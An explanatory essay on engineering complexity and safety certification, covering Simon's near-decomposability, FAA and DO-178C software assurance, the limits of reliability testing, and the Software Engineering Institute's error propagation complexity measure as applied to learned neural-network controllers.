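# Complexity, verification and the demand that learned controllers be comprehensible

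## What "complex" means, and what it would mean to require comprehensibility

In engineering, complexity is whatever makes a system hard to understand, predict and check. It matters most where a failure can kill people, because someone must show, before the system enters service, that it will behave as intended. Engineers usually do this by decomposition. They divide the system into parts that separate teams can design and check largely on their own, then argue that the whole is sound because the parts and their connections are. This method works less well as the parts and their interactions multiply. It is also hard to apply to neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between these units (the weights), so nobody has written down the rule that the finished network follows or assigned a job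 to each unit. Engineers now let such networks steer cars and operate other software, so how much anyone must understand of their inner workings has become a practical question.

### A thermostat and the terms of control

A *controller*, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, is the part of a system that turns measurements into actions. A household thermostat measures the air temperature and switches a furnace on or off. The thermostat, furnace and room form a *closed loop*, because switching the furnace on or off changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next. A closed loop can work badly even when its controller has no faults. A thermostat mounted directly above a radiator, for example, will shut the furnace off while the far side of the room is still cold.

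A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For the thermostat, it might require keeping the room between 18 and 22 °C while the outside temperature is above −15 °C, and never leaving the furnace running if the sensor fails. *Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification is right for the intended use. A thermostat that meets this specification would still be wrong for an orchid grower who needs 24 °C. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, asks for evidence of both verification and validation. Under the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), a company developing a custom chip should validate all of the chip's requirements before it relies on having met them.

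A *learned controller* is one whose behaviour comes from training or artificial evolution rather than a hand-written rule. Suppose a manufacturer trains a small neural network on records of several thousand winter evenings. The network receives the time, the weather and the temperature of every room, and switches the furnace on or off. It may well save fuel, for instance by heating the house shortly before the residents come home. The manufacturer can print every weight and still be unable to tell which ones start the furnace at five o'clock.

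### Five things the word can measure

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave an early and still useful definition of complexity. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system complex if it has many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way", so that inferring the properties of the whole is not trivial even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. He chose not to formalize the definition, and it combines several quantities that can vary separately.

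Parts and connections are the easiest aspects of complexity to count. SEBoK's *Complexity (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, reproduces a definition from the international standards bodies in which complexity is the degree to which a design is difficult to understand because of numerous components or relationships among them. Variety also adds complexity, since a thousand different parts take more study than a thousand copies of one.

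Another mathematical measure, developed by Andrey Kolmogorov and others in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object. A short program can reproduce a large object if it is regular, but a random object needs a program about as long as itself. Computer scientists more often count the states a system can be in, or ask how quickly the computing resources needed to answer a question about the system grow with its size.

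Other writers define complexity by emergence, meaning behaviour of the whole that cannot be seen in the parts. Foresight's *Science Review Summary*, a British government digest from 2004, gives the stock examples: nobody can work out the behaviour of an ant colony from a single ant, or that of the World Wide Web from its computers and data links.

How hard a system is to understand depends partly on the observer. In *Complexity*, Adcock, Sillitto and Sheard distinguish objective complexity from subjective complexity. Objective complexity is the extent to which nobody could predict a system's future states, however much they knew about its present and past. Subjective complexity is how hard the system is for a given observer to understand, and training and familiarity can reduce it.

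Even a system of thermostats can be complex by one of these measures and simple by another. An apartment block with 1,000 identical thermostats, in flats so well insulated that no heat passes between them, has 2^1000 possible combinations of furnaces being on or off, a 302-digit number. Yet one sentence describes the system, and an inspector can check it flat by flat. A single thermostat that follows a stored table of 8,760 hourly target temperatures for the year, chosen by rolling dice, has a shortest description about as long as the table, but checking it is clerical work. Two devices are enough for emergence. If a heater that runs below 21 °C shares a room with an air conditioner that runs above 20 °C, both will run against each other indefinitely between those temperatures, although each works exactly as specified. The learned thermostat may be smaller than the apartment block by every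 count, yet its manufacturer may find it the hardest of the four systems to comprehend.

Systems engineers disagree about which systems to call complex. *A Complexity Primer for Systems Engineers* (Sheard, Cook and colleagues, 2015) calls a car "complicated", because its many parts interact in fixed ways, and reserves "complex" for systems such as transport networks, whose autonomous parts organise themselves into patterns. Sommerville's *What is Complexity* reports the opposing view that conventionally engineered systems can be complex too, since people cannot always predict their characteristics either. The disagreement mostly doesn't matter for verification, because reviewers may be unable to follow even a flight computer that never adapts.

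### How aviation draws the line

Aviation standards have defined complexity in terms of comprehension and checkability. *Certification Considerations for Highly-Integrated or Complex Aircraft Systems* (ARP4754, 1996), from SAE, an engineering society that publishes recommended practices for aircraft makers, defines a system as complex if tests alone cannot show its safety and its logic is difficult to comprehend without analytical tools. The FAA's current definition, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), omits the condition about tests and defines a system as complex when its operation, its failure modes or the effects of its failures are "difficult to comprehend without the aid of analytical methods".

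For electronic hardware, the governing standard, DO-254 (2000), defines "simple" rather than "complex", and anything that isn't simple is complex by default. As the FAA explains it, a custom device is simple only if a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it functions correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. Reviewers look at the number and simplicity of its functions and interfaces, how many internal states it has, and whether its blocks work independently. Under the guidance, an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex. The European regulator, EASA, applies the same test in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), which it wrote jointly with the FAA.

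DO-254 defines complexity by whether anyone can check the device completely, while the FAA's system-level definition depends on whether anyone can follow how the system works. An on-off thermostat is clearly simple under both. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, though the FAA has tried to find one.

The classification determines what evidence a manufacturer must provide. For a simple device, complete testing and analysis of its functions are enough, with modest paperwork. For a complex one, the manufacturer must add what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show that the errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. Part of the evidence concerns how the system was built, because evidence about the finished system is not enough. As early as 1982, the FAA wrote in *AC 25.1309-1* that the growth of system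 complexity had made it hard, in certain cases, to judge the effects of failures responsibly from conventional analysis, tests and historical data.

### Why understanding fails as systems grow

A system of n parts, each either on or off, has 2^n states. Ten parts give 1,024 states and twenty give just over a million. Three hundred give about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80). The number of possible inputs grows in the same way. If the learned thermostat has ten sensors and each reports one of 256 values, it can receive 2^80 different inputs. A laboratory testing a billion of them per second would need about 38 million years to test them all.

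A large system is not necessarily intractable, as the apartment block shows. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who must find the whole combination at once faces 100^10 possibilities and should expect to try half of them, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and should expect to need about 500 tries, even though the number of possible combinations is the same.

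Most real systems fall apart less cleanly, and for them Simon worked out the idea of *near-decomposability*. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, with a thermometer in every cubicle. If T_i is the temperature of cubicle i, and all cubicles have the same heat capacity, then

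dT_i/dt = Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i),

where r_ij measures how readily heat flows between cubicles i and j. The coefficient is large for neighbours within a room, small for neighbours across a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Write the coefficients as a table with the cubicles of each room next to one another, and all the large numbers gather in square blocks along the diagonal. Everything outside the blocks stays below some small number ε.

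In the short run, each room settles to its own temperature almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. With 1,000 cubicles in 100 rooms of ten, an analyst who knew nothing about the layout would have to consider 499,500 pairs of cubicles. Near-decomposability reduces this to 4,500 pairs of cubicles, 45 in each room, followed by 4,950 pairs of rooms.

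When engineers decompose a system, they assume that ε is small. If every door in the building is open, this assumption fails. Heat crosses between rooms as easily as it moves within them, so a room-by-room analysis gives wrong answers even though the floor plan has not changed. Interactions matter in software too. According to *Dealing with complexity in large scale complex IT systems*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, most unreliability in software comes from relatively simple components interacting in circumstances that the designer had not foreseen. A reader's notes on *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)* report Simon's remark that complex systems without hierarchy may to a considerable extent escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would exceed our memory and our powers of calculation.

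In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied what happens when people operate such systems, and he separated two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has *tight coupling* if there is so little slack between its parts that a disturbance spreads from one to the next before anyone can intervene. Universities have only the first property and dams only the second, while nuclear power stations have both. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a lamp on the control panel went out. The lamp indicated only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut.

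Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will sooner or later have serious accidents whatever their operators do, and that added safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. Later researchers disputed that such accidents are inevitable, pointing to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have both properties but have run for long periods with few disasters. His distinction is still valid despite that objection, and it helps explain why comprehension matters more in some control loops than in others. If a stone house takes a day to cool, its residents have hours to notice a faulty thermostat, but the pilot of an unstable aircraft may have only a second or two to notice a fault.

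### What analysability costs

Designers can keep ε small by forbidding interactions. They give each module a narrow interface, isolate the modules so that a failure in one does not spread, and avoid components that serve two purposes. In a house this might mean one thermostat per room, with no communication between them. An engineer can then analyse the heating one room at a time. But the restriction also prevents the system from saving energy in ways that a controller reading all the rooms could, such as using warmth that leaks from the kitchen or leaving the living room unheated because the sun will reach it in an hour.

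Sheard and colleagues argue that if engineers allow only deterministic behaviour, the system is limited by the behaviours they prescribe and does not extend well to environments nobody planned for. They draw on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many degrees of control as the environment has degrees of freedom. A controller for a complicated task must therefore be somewhat complicated too. For example, a thermostat with a single on-off switch cannot hold both temperature and humidity steady.

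It is harder to say how much the restriction limits the quality of designs. Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all those that are thinkable, so an engineer who insists on them searches only a very small part of the possible designs. The best design found there can at most equal the best design overall, but most of the excluded designs are worthless anyway. A restricted search is also easier to carry out, as the clicking safe shows. Engineers who accept the restriction may therefore end up with better products than engineers who reject it and search blindly. However, training and artificial evolution can now search the excluded designs with some success, and evolution has produced a working circuit among them.

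Some writers hold that large systems have long been too complex to engineer by breaking them into parts. The British government's Foresight programme commissioned *Complexity and emergent behaviour in ICT systems* from two computer scientists, Bullock and Cliff (2004). According to Foresight's digest of the report, the data systems underlying modern society had become too large for traditional engineering to make sense of. Designers could not be confident that such systems would behave predictably, and the central control that traditional engineering prefers would slow them to a halt. Once "divide and rule" analysis fails, people need new ways of understanding, which did not yet exist in 2004. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam (2005) went further in *About engineering complex systems*, claiming to demonstrate fundamental limits to any engineering that proceeds by decomposition.

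The digest argues mostly from examples, such as the power blackouts that spread across North America from minor incidents, and does not measure where the old methods stop working. It holds that emergent behaviour need not be unpredictable, and that researchers might find the underlying laws within a few years, after which engineers could build complex products as predictable as simple ones. People had come to depend on systems that nobody could analyse as a whole, and the digest reports that industrial customers wanted more assurance of predictable behaviour than the knowledge of the day could give them.

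### Levels, and how much to require

"Understanding a controller" can mean several things, because people can describe the same controller at several levels. Sheard and colleagues regard the need for more than one level of description as a mark of complex systems in general. Five levels are useful for describing a learned controller, and the learned thermostat is the example here.

1. The physical device: the chip, with its transistors, voltages and operating temperature.
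2. Units and weights: the arithmetic of the network, multiplication by multiplication.
3. Internal features or modules: groups of units that jointly represent something, such as "the residents will be home soon".
4. The input-output policy: which measurements lead to which action, whatever happens in between.
5. The closed loop: the network together with the furnace, the house, the weather and the people who open windows.

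A level is *analysable* if people, with the help of tools, can predict and explain behaviour at that level from the parts and their connections. This requires much more than being able to inspect the level. Anyone can read every weight of the network and compute its output for a given input, but running the network on one evening's data explains nothing about the next evening.

A regulator or a cautious manufacturer could then impose one of three requirements. The *strong requirement* is that every level must be analysable. The *middle requirement* is that at least one level above the units and weights must be analysable. Under the *weak requirement*, the mechanism need not be analysable, but the maker must show that the system has certain stated properties, for example that the furnace never runs with a broken sensor.

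Conventional engineering comes fairly close to meeting the strong requirement, extravagant as it sounds. Physicists can explain the transistor, circuit designers the logic gate and programmers the code, and each group treats the level below as a finished component. Near-decomposability justifies this, and Simon observes that careful scientists who treat a very intricate subsystem as elementary "usually get away with it". In a learned controller, the chain of explanations breaks between the weights and the policy, although anyone can read the weights and observe the policy.

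People who favour the middle requirement hope to repair that break from above, through *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, usually at the level of features. A correct explanation would be valuable because it would give grounds for expecting certain behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested. The risk is that a tidy explanation may leave out something the network also relies on.

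The weak requirement is appealing because passengers care whether the aircraft stays up, not why. But it covers only the properties that someone thought to state. The two devices working against each other in one room would each pass verification against its own specification. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, raises this concern, arguing that without understanding a complex system's emergent properties, nobody can fully understand the system or claim confidence in its safety.

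Makers who work under the weak requirement have several tools. They can state an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as an outside temperature above −15 °C for a thermostat. They can use *reachability analysis* to compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter from given starting states, and check that no room temperature in the set exceeds 22 °C. They can add *run-time assurance*, a simple, fully checked monitor that overrides the unverified controller before the system leaves a safe region, as a mechanical cut-out does when it shuts off the furnace regardless of the network's output. They can also assemble the evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use.

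All of this assumes, correctly, that people can verify a property without understanding the mechanism. They can also understand a mechanism without being able to verify what it will do, although one definition that SEBoK's *Complex (glossary)* quotes from the standards bodies combines the two as "difficult to understand and verify". Weather models are an example of understanding without verification. Adcock and colleagues describe chaotic systems whose deterministic rules people can write down in full, but disturbances too small to measure may change the outcome, so knowing the rules isn't enough to predict what the system will do. An example of verification without understanding would be a sealed chip that reads one of 1,024 temperatures, stores only whether the furnace is on, and outputs "on" or "off". A technician can test all 2,048 combinations in an afternoon and know exactly what the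 chip will do in each, without knowing whether it contains logic gates, a stored table or a neural network.

However, the technician does need to know one fact about the inside of the chip, which is that it has no other memory. If it also kept a hidden count of the days since installation, it could pass all 2,048 tests and still switch the furnace off permanently next January.

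## Flight software and the FAA's attempt to measure what is too complex to certify

Airliners rely on software to move their control surfaces, manage fuel and warn pilots of high ground. An error in some of these programs could destroy the aircraft. Regulators therefore have to decide how rare such an error must be and what evidence would persuade them.

Under American regulations, a failure is catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and such failures are allowed only if they are "extremely improbable". FAA guidance defines this as so unlikely that the failure is not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, or a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

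John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, explains where the number could have come from in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). He supposes that a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of a type and that each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failure conditions. To keep the combined rate to one occurrence in ten million hours, each condition can occur on average only once in a billion hours.

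Manufacturers now build some aircraft types by the thousand. A fleet of 5,000, each flying about 100,000 hours, would accumulate about 500 million hours. If all 100 failure conditions occurred at the permitted rate, the fleet would suffer about 50 catastrophes. Real fleets suffer far fewer. European guidance describes the permitted rate only as an accepted aid to engineering judgement, but safety analyses still have to meet it.

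### Why testing cannot reach the target

The obvious way to show that a program rarely fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Suppose that it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). After a test with no failures, statisticians can give a 95% upper bound on λ, which is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

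e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

To bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹, the testers need three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years, and a thousand simulators would take 342 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the testers would then need 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. The tests must also reproduce the mix of situations in real flight, including the rare ones.

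In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center found that the classical statistical methods for quantifying software reliability all required far too much testing. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers find and fix faults. These models required too much testing as well.

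Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees T hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another t hours at T/(T + t). This assessor would give a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing an even chance of getting through the next 10,000. An assessor can be much more confident than this after a short test only by having been very confident before it.

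Engineers' standard remedy for unreliable hardware is to install two or three copies. If two pumps fail independently, each with probability 1 in 10,000 in a given hour, both fail in that hour with probability 1 in 100 million. Copying a program does not protect against its mistakes, because every copy contains them. Some engineers therefore proposed having several teams write separate programs from the same specification, with the programs voting on each output.

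In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the experimenters ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. Most versions failed very rarely, but more than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, and programmers working separately will make mistakes on the same ones.

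Separate versions can still help, because they don't fail together every time, but the experiment undermined the practice of multiplying their failure probabilities. A companion paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, adds that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at the reliability aviation needs. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, somebody would have to run them together for billions of hours.

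These results apply to very demanding targets. The required testing time falls in proportion as the allowed failure rate rises. For a less serious class of failure, the guidance allows a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 300,000 failure-free hours would be enough. A hundred test rigs could accumulate them in about four months. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they should do so where they can because people who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. He concedes that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case.

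### What DO-178C demands instead

Regulators accept evidence that airborne software is correct in place of a measured failure rate. The industry standard DO-178C (2012) specifies this evidence. Rushby describes it as essentially a series of supplements to its predecessor, DO-178B (1992), covering newer techniques such as mathematical proof and generating code from models.

The standard grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. DO-178B listed 66 objectives, such as producing a plan or carrying out a review. All 66 applied at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. Some objectives required work by people independent of the development team. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the objectives.

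Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by redirecting the engines' exhaust forwards. One requirement might be that they open only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Engineers refine this into detailed software requirements, and a programmer writes code to meet them. Reviewers compare the code with the requirements and record which parts correspond. Every requirement must have corresponding code, and vice versa. Testers then write tests based on the requirements, without tailoring them to the code, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. This measurement is called *structural coverage*.

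At Level A the testers must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false item, such as "on the ground". A decision is the whole expression, here "on the ground AND lever pulled". The tests must make every condition and every decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change its decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

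Three tests achieve this for the thrust reversers:

1. On the ground, lever pulled: the reversers open.
2. In the air, lever pulled: they stay shut.
3. On the ground, lever not pulled: they stay shut.

The first two tests differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the first and third differ only in the lever. The remaining combination, in the air with the lever untouched, is not needed. A weaker criterion might require only that the decision be true in one test and false in another, which the first test and the remaining combination would satisfy. Those two tests would miss the mistake of writing OR where the requirement meant AND, which would open the reversers in flight if the pilot touched the lever. The second test catches that mistake. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC typically needs about eleven tests, compared with 1,024 for all the combinations.

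Rushby points out that the criterion does more than ensure thorough testing. Testers must cover every branch of the code with tests written from the requirements, and they will fail unless the requirements are about as detailed as the code. They will also find code that no requirement calls for, which might otherwise do something unintended in flight.

All of this assumes that people can read the code and say what each part is for. The program that runs a trained neural network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and one set of inputs may exercise nearly every line of it. A reviewer can trace the loop to a requirement to "compute the network's output", but the controller's behaviour depends on the weights, and no requirement specifies what any weight should be. Treating the network's units as decisions to be tested does not help much. Many networks use units that output zero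 unless their weighted input is positive, so each unit is in effect on or off. For a network of 300 such units, a tester might need only a handful of inputs to see every unit both on and off, out of up to 2^300 possible patterns. The tester would then have 100% coverage but would have learned almost nothing about the network's behaviour. European regulators have since begun to write separate rules for machine learning.

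### Whether evidence of correctness gives a failure rate

Even for conventional code, this system has a gap that Rushby calls a conundrum. The safety targets are probabilities, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures and 10⁻⁷ for the next most serious class, but the objectives of DO-178B concern correctness, and manufacturers meet more of them at the higher levels. Nobody can convert 66 satisfied objectives into a failure rate, and it isn't obvious why meeting one more objective should make a program a hundred times as reliable.

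Rushby's answer uses an idea that he credits to Strigini, Littlewood and others. Call software *perfect* if it will never cause a safety failure however long it operates. This is a stronger property than correctness, because correct software meets the requirements that someone wrote down, while perfect software meets the requirements that they should have written down. Few people would accept that a Level A program is certainly perfect, but many would accept that it might be, and that it is likelier to be perfect than a Level B program. If a perfect program never fails, then

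P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect).

Regulators of nuclear shutdown systems assume that the software is imperfect, set the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second factor is below about one in a thousand demands. That takes about 3,000 failure-free trials at 95% confidence. If they accepted a 90% chance that good development had made the software perfect, 300 trials would support the same claim. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, set the second factor to 1, and rely entirely on the development process to make imperfection improbable.

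Taken literally, this means that following DO-178B leaves roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection, and Rushby doesn't believe it. Writing in about 2012, he notes that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. But software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, on programs with far less than a billion hours of use, so he suggests an actual failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also fly and test complete aircraft extensively, which might put the second factor below 10⁻³. The first factor would then be only about 10⁻⁴. These are rough guesses, and Rushby says he is cutting corners, for instance by ignoring the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand. Still, they show how far the safety record could depend on things other than the standard.

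Rushby mentions several possible explanations for the safety record. Investigators study every accident and incident for lessons, the basic design of airliners changes slowly, and a small number of experienced companies build them. The FAA also relies on manufacturers' own engineers, whom it has approved to check compliance and who may know their systems better than an outsider could. If these factors account for much of the record, a newcomer who satisfied every objective of DO-178C might not match it. He was already worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms without a tradition of safety.

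According to Rushby, essentially all of the failures that did occur came from improper requirements, and none came from programming errors. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software responded to false readings from a sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

*Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), an FAA-sponsored survey of accidents, describes the same pattern between whole systems. It covers cases in which a fault in one component spread through others. The downstream components typically reacted as specified, so checking them against DO-178C would have revealed nothing. In 2008, near Learmonth, Australia, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 began to send spikes of false data about the angle between the wings and the airflow. The flight-control computers did not adequately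 check whether the data were reasonable, and they pitched the aircraft abruptly down. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries.

Because of accidents like this, the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, never software by itself. But the number of possible interactions is growing. On older aircraft the autopilot and the flight management system each had their own computers and exchanged messages, while on newer ones many critical functions share a computer and a network. Rushby cites a trend of flight software doubling in size every two years, and worries that the interactions may become too complex for anyone to scrutinise effectively.

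### The complexity of a safety argument

In 2014 the FAA asked for research to define and measure complexity in aircraft electronics, and to identify the level above which no one could assure a system's safety. It gave the work to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

Sarah Sheard, who led the project, began with doubts about the assignment. In *Reducing Complexity in Software & Systems*, a Software Engineering Institute interview from early in the project, she says she had found no definition of complexity in the literature more useful than a dictionary's. She also argues that nobody can really measure complexity, because a measurement is a simplification. Another difficulty was that people get better at dealing with complicated things. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was the most complex thing that had ever flown, and it now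 looks ridiculously simple, so a limit that is right this year could be wrong once engineers have a better tool.

The team considered 35 candidate measures. They first counted things such as lines of code and architectural elements, but could not establish a clear link between these counts and safety. They then decided to measure the work of showing that a system is safe, so that a system would count as complex if the argument for its safety was long (Sheard, Konrad and colleagues, 2017, *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*).

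A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Nobody knows how long the case will be until the aircraft is almost complete, and by then it is too late to choose a simpler design, so the team needed something they could count in an early diagram. They chose the number of ways a failure in one component can reach another, because reviewers have to check that each one leads to nothing dangerous.

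They called the result *error propagation complexity*, or EPC:

EPC = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k F(i,j,k) × R(i,j,k)

The first sum runs over the system's modes, such as take-off, cruise and landing. The second runs over the components active in each mode, and the third over each component's propagation points, which are the places where a failure can leave the component, such as an output port. F is the number of different failures that can leave through a given point, and R is the fan-out, the number of other components those failures can reach from that point.

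In *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance* (2017), Sheard works through a small example, a stepper motor that helps control an engine's thrust. The system has one mode, in which a control unit sends commands over a data bus to an actuator, which drives the motor. The bus counts as a component because it can be the source of a failure, and the surrounding environment also counts as one. Each of the five components has one propagation point, which leads to one other component, so the fan-out is always 1. Three kinds of failure can enter from the environment, four can pass from the control unit to the bus, three from the bus to the actuator, three from the actuator to the motor, and three from the motor back to the environment. These add up to an EPC of 16.

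A wheel-brake system with 20 components scored 34. The score rises with the number of components each propagation point leads to. Each of the system's two command units has one propagation point that leads to a single component and another that leads to three, so the pair contributes 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. The two pumps and the hydraulic accumulator contribute 1 each, and the wheel contributes nothing because no failure passes from it to another component. A second design of the same system scored 30. For a larger example, the team took the top-level design of a hypothetical aircraft from a NASA report. It had 28 components, eight more than the brake system, but about 200 propagations in flight mode alone.

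Engineers can apply the measure early or automate it, and different people who applied it to the two smaller systems got similar answers. In their talk *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance*, Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017) note that it is also the first link between system complexity and safety that the team knew of. They suggest using it to compare rival designs or to estimate a manufacturer's own checking effort.

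It is less clear how well the measure tracks the difficulty of review. The motor system that scored 16 was a redesign of one that scored 17, only 6% more. But the original's safety case had 76 steps, compared with 40 for the redesign, and Sheard and colleagues estimate that it takes two to three times as much effort to review. The redesign used a hypothetical piece of hardware that ruled out one troublesome kind of failure. Ruling out that failure made many steps of the safety case unnecessary but lowered the score by only one.

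The formula also counts only failures, so it would not count a conflict like the one between the heater and the air conditioner. The team recommended extending the method to cover dangerous interactions between components that work properly, as well as timing and computer security problems.

### How review time became a limit

To turn a count into a limit, the team needed to know how quickly people can review propagations and how much time they have. They had almost no data on review speed. One member read the safety cases for the two motor designs, twice each, and took between 5.7 and 11 minutes. The team used the resulting rate, about half a minute per propagation, as the best case. For the worst case, they used a rule of thumb from software inspection, four pages an hour, which gives about 1.3 minutes per propagation.

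They then imagined an aircraft whose electronics contained 100 subsystems the size of the motor, 30 the size of the brakes and 10 the size of the NASA example, for a total EPC of 5,110. They assumed that reviewers must go through every propagation 60 times, once for each combination of 30 hazards and two modes. They also assumed a team of three readers and one supervisor, each able to concentrate for only 180 minutes a day. On these assumptions the review would take 3 to 10 years, or 12.2 to 39.9 staff-years, which is 2.4 to 7.8 staff-years per 1,000 propagations.

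The team based its estimate of the time available on the Boeing 787, which took the FAA about 200,000 staff hours to certify, or 100 staff-years over eight years. They assumed that half of this went on electronics. Fifty staff-years is enough for an EPC of about 6,400 at 7.8 staff-years per thousand units of EPC, or about 21,000 at 2.4. They tentatively recommended treating systems with an EPC below 6,400 as assurable, those between 6,400 and 21,000 as borderline, and those above 21,000 as too complex to assure.

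Sheard and colleagues say that many of these numbers are speculative and that readers should treat the boundary very cautiously. The sizes and mixture of the subsystems were invented, the NASA design was incomplete, and the reader who set the best case may have been reading for comprehension rather than looking for mistakes. Small changes to the assumptions change the limit considerably. An appendix containing the team's earlier calculation puts the lower threshold at 2,500 and assumes that the FAA spent between 20 and 40 staff-years on the 787's electronics. If the final method used 20 staff-years instead of 50, it would give limits of about 2,600 and 8,300.

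Even with perfect data, the limit would reflect the FAA's budget for reviewers. If the FAA hired twice as many, the limit would double, although no aircraft would have become easier to understand. The limit also takes the effort spent on the 787 as the standard. According to FlightGlobal, a joint review by Boeing and the FAA called the certification model for that aircraft "antiquated" because it applied the same rules as for a simpler, small aircraft. Sheard's team wanted to try the formula next on a real aircraft programme.

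The idea behind the limit seems more durable than the figures. If somebody has to examine every interaction before a system can enter service, a system with too many interactions cannot enter service, however good it is, because qualified people and time are limited.

### Counting the paths through a neural network

The formula deliberately excludes the complexity inside each component, which checks on individual components under standards such as DO-178C are supposed to address. A manufacturer could therefore replace a hand-written controller with a neural network and get the same score, provided that the same failures could spread from it to the same parts of the system. But the checks on the controller itself depend on readable code.

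Sheard and colleagues did not apply their formula to neural networks, but it could be applied by counting every unit as a component. Consider a small network with 5 inputs, six layers of 50 units and 5 outputs, in which everything in one layer feeds everything in the next. If the network has a single mode and each input or unit can fail only by having the wrong value, the inputs contribute 5 × 50 = 250 propagations. Each of the five steps between the 50-unit layers contributes 50 × 50 = 2,500, or 12,500 in all, and the last layer contributes 50 × 5 = 250. The total of 13,000 is in the middle of the borderline range for all the electronics of an airliner, and a review would take between 31 and 101 staff-years at the team's rates.

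This is a misuse of the measure. The team meant it for diagrams of major components, such as pumps and computers, that have distinct jobs and known ways of failing. A unit in a network has no specification, so nobody can say what it would mean for its value to be wrong. The units also seldom fail separately, since they are all arithmetic on the same chip. When a network does something dangerous, most likely training produced a bad rule and every unit computed it correctly, and the formula doesn't count that kind of failure. The review rates don't transfer either, because they come from someone reading short English sentences about motors and data buses, and no one knows how to write such a sentence about the 17th unit in the third layer.

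The calculation still gives a useful estimate of how much work the strong requirement would take if it meant a separate argument for every unit. In this network the number of propagations equals the number of connections between units, so it grows with the square of the layer width. With 100 units in each layer, the total would be 51,000, far above the upper limit. A network with a billion connections would need at least 2.4 million staff-years.

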